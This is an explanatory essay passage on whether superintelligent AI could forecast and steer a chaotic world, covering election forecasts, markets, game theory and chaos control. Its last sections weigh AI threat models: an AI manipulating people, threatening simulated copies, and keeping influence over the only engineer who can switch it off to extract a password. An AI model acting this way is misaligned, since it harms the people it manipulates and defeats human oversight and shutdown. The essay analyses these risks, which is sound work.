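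*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,171 people played a voting game. A vote cost $1, and each player won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Raising the published chance of victory from 50% to 70% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points. Forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect, perhaps because a 55% vote share sounds like a closer race than an 87% chance of winning, though both can describe the same polls.

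The effect in a real election may be smaller, because people also vote out of duty and party loyalty. One commenter on a Columbia University statistics blog expects polls to affect voters much more in primaries with many similar candidates than in a contest between two opposing parties (*about those claims that the election forecasts hurt the democrats in november*, 2021).

Forecasts also influence other forecasters. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the US House of Representatives, because its model had misread partial results. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on a betting market then rose above 50% and that government bond yields jumped. If traders relied on a superintelligence's forecasts, market prices would be a poor independent check on its accuracy.

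Warnings are a special case, because people often publish them in the hope of being wrong. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, cites the Biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented, and the city survived. Suppose an AI forecasts a 60% chance of a pandemic and governments respond by reducing it to 10%. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, though the warning may have saved many lives.

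It could avoid this by making two forecasts, 60% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act. This is more useful to a government but harder to check, since only one condition will be met. AI has also recently been weakest, compared with the top superforecasters, on conditional questions like these.

### Opponents and competitors

Some people want forecasts about them to fail. Suppose an attacker can raid one of two ports and the defender can guard only one. If the port is unguarded, a raid is worth 3 to the attacker in the north and 1 in the south. A raid on a guarded port is worth nothing. If the defender can predict the attacker's choice, the attacker gets nothing.

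The attacker can prevent this by choosing at random, with a 25% chance of going north. If the defender guards the south, the raid is worth 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average. If she guards the north, it is worth 1 × 3/4, which is also 0.75. The best possible forecast is a 25% chance that the attacker goes north, and its irreducible error is 0.1875 however intelligent the defender is.

People are bad at randomizing in their heads, as the made-up strings of coin tosses showed, so a superintelligence could exploit anyone who tried. Rolling dice would prevent this, but randomizing hides only which option the attacker will take, and a defender with enough ships would not need to know that.

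Traders make each other's forecasts less profitable even if they don't mean to. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if a party wins an election. If only one trader works out that the party has a 64% chance, she can buy at a profit until the price reaches 64 cents. If ten traders work it out at the same moment, they bid the price up almost immediately and share a much smaller profit. AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive" because people look for patterns in prices and trade on them until they disappear.

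When more good forecasters trade, the price therefore becomes a better forecast of the election, but its changes become harder to predict. An AI's trading profits could fall to zero even as its forecasts of real events became more accurate.

Competition might also make events less stable. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) modeled several forecasters, such as hedge funds, that all influence the outcome they are predicting and keep correcting their errors. Their forecasts settle on the right answer if they correct slowly enough for their level of influence, but the system can become chaotic if their combined influence is too large.

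Suppose the reaction to the forecast in the turnout example were three times as strong, so that f(x) = 150 − 1.5x. The correct forecast is still 60%, but a forecaster who starts at 70% and keeps replacing each forecast with the result it would produce will publish 45%, then 82.5%, then about 26%, getting further from 60% each time.

Piliouras and Yu's forecasters use a simple learning rule that reacts only to past errors. More capable forecasters might notice the pattern and go straight to the stable answer, so this result is only weak evidence that a market full of superintelligent traders would be chaotic.

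### Whether capable AIs would make the future harder to predict

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover next year would already have made the discovery.

Forecasters can still estimate the chance of a discovery without knowing what it will be, as they did when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, though that estimate was much too low. A superintelligence could also predict many human discoveries by making them first. It could not predict its own later discoveries this way, or those of an equally capable rival, and those would probably matter most in a world with many such AIs.

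Such a world is also likely to be harder to forecast because AIs can react to news and to each other within seconds, and they can randomize properly. And two equally capable opponents cannot both predict each other perfectly if each wants to do the opposite of what the other expects.

But AIs might be more predictable than people in some ways. If a government and its rival use the same model, each could ask its own copy what the other side's copy would advise. AIs that cooperate may also want to be predictable, because it is hard to make agreements with a partner who acts at random. AI Impacts adds that anyone who makes plans has a reason to reduce chaos. Engineers already put machines on rails and smooth the flow of traffic, and a superintelligence might do much more of this.

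The effect could therefore go either way, and would probably depend on how much the AIs compete. Human forecasters seem likely to do worse, because events would move faster and past examples would be less relevant. The AIs' lead could then grow even if everyone's forecasts became less accurate. For example, if the human score worsened from 0.13 to 0.20 and the AI score from 0.12 to 0.16, the lead would quadruple from 0.01 to 0.04.

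### Steering a system that nobody can predict

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's LessWrong essay on chaos accepted that a superintelligence could not predict everything but argued that this would not limit its actions much. One pointed out that people cope with unpredictable weather by finding ways to handle whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where she can control it, away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

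Steering a system can be much easier than forecasting it, as pinball shows. Each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by about five. To predict the position to within a centimeter after 12 bounces, a forecaster who sees the ball only once must measure it to within 0.00000000004 meters, less than the width of an atom. No instrument could measure it precisely enough to forecast 30 bounces. But a player who could measure and nudge the ball after every bounce could keep it on course for a thousand bounces with a good ruler, because an error of 2 millimeters would grow to only a centimeter before the next correction.

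(A real player can act only when the ball reaches her flippers, and it usually bounces several times in between.)

Chaos can even help, because a tiny push grows into a large effect. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a general method for controlling chaotic systems. The controller waits until the system comes close to the desired path, then makes a small adjustment each time it begins to drift away.

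A forecaster can control some systems without monitoring them. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but it will balance upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. For a single rigid pendulum 20 centimeters long, moving the pivot a centimeter each way about 32 times a second is enough.

A planner can also avoid relying on anything unpredictable. Another reader suggested that people with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that work however chaotic events turn out, rather than for predictions of those events. A plan that needs five independent predictions to come true, each with an 80% chance, succeeds only 33% of the time. A good planner would prefer a plan with three independent routes to the goal, each with a 70% chance of working, because there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will work.

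The main counter-argument is that a forecaster can steer events only while she can keep intervening in them. If the pinball player has to stop steering after a last measurement accurate to a tenth of a millimeter, the ball will be more than a centimeter off course within three bounces. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their methods every day to control it.

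Opponents make steering harder too. A reader argued that people much less intelligent than the AI could cancel its small interventions if they could respond faster than it intervenes. They could also base their decisions on a source of randomness that it can't influence. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could control the world with a few clever interventions, but it would be weaker if the AI could watch and act all the time, because the AI would then probably respond faster than they could.

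The argument from chaos also risks ruling out things people have already done. Chaos limits human plans too, yet people have landed on the Moon and survived winters in Antarctica. Showing that a superintelligence could do little more than people can would require showing that people have already found most of the regularities useful for planning, but continued progress in science suggests that many are left to find.

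### The safety arguments that chaos weakens

AI Impacts discusses several arguments about the dangers of AI that depend on detailed prediction. In the most extreme one, an AI says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a long chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because chaos would make the chain unpredictable at several points, but it says few people's concerns depend on such a story. The table gives more serious arguments.

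| Argument | What it requires | Problem caused by chaos |
|---|---|---|
| An AI could find words that would make a particular person do almost anything | A simulation of how she would respond | The simulation may soon stop matching her |
| An AI could threaten to torture simulated copies of a person, who could not be sure that she wasn't one of them | Copies that she cannot tell from herself | Exact copies may be impossible |
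| AIs could make deals without communicating, by predicting each other's choices | Reliable predictions of the other side's decision | It works only for decisions that chaos does not affect |
| Simulating a brain sets an upper limit on how hard human-level AI is to build | A simulation that leaves out most of the fine detail | The fine detail may matter, perhaps down to the atoms |

Chaos probably weakens the threat about copies least, because a simulated person would only have to be similar enough to the original, at the moment of the threat, to wonder which one she was. Her behavior could diverge from the original's soon afterward.

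The argument about brains has also become less important, because human-level AI does not have to reproduce any particular brain, and today's systems are not designed to. Heninger and Johnson suggest that some human abilities may depend on chaos. A reader replied that if chaos is useful to a brain, a random number generator should be equally useful to a computer.

Manipulation matters more. AI Impacts thinks that the best way to predict people may be to use rules of thumb about their behavior, and that what anyone could achieve with these might be fairly limited. It suggests checking how successfully people have brainwashed each other, but has not done so. A reader objected that people are already easy to manipulate, and that ordinary manipulators don't need simulations. A scammer who writes to a million people and deceives one in ten thousand gets a hundred victims without predicting who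 they will be.

One particular person, such as the only engineer who can switch an AI off, is harder to influence. But an AI that talked to her every day could adjust to each of her answers. If it needed constant contact to keep her under its influence, ending that contact might free her, provided she had only been acting on its latest suggestions. It would not undo the harm if she had already given away a password.
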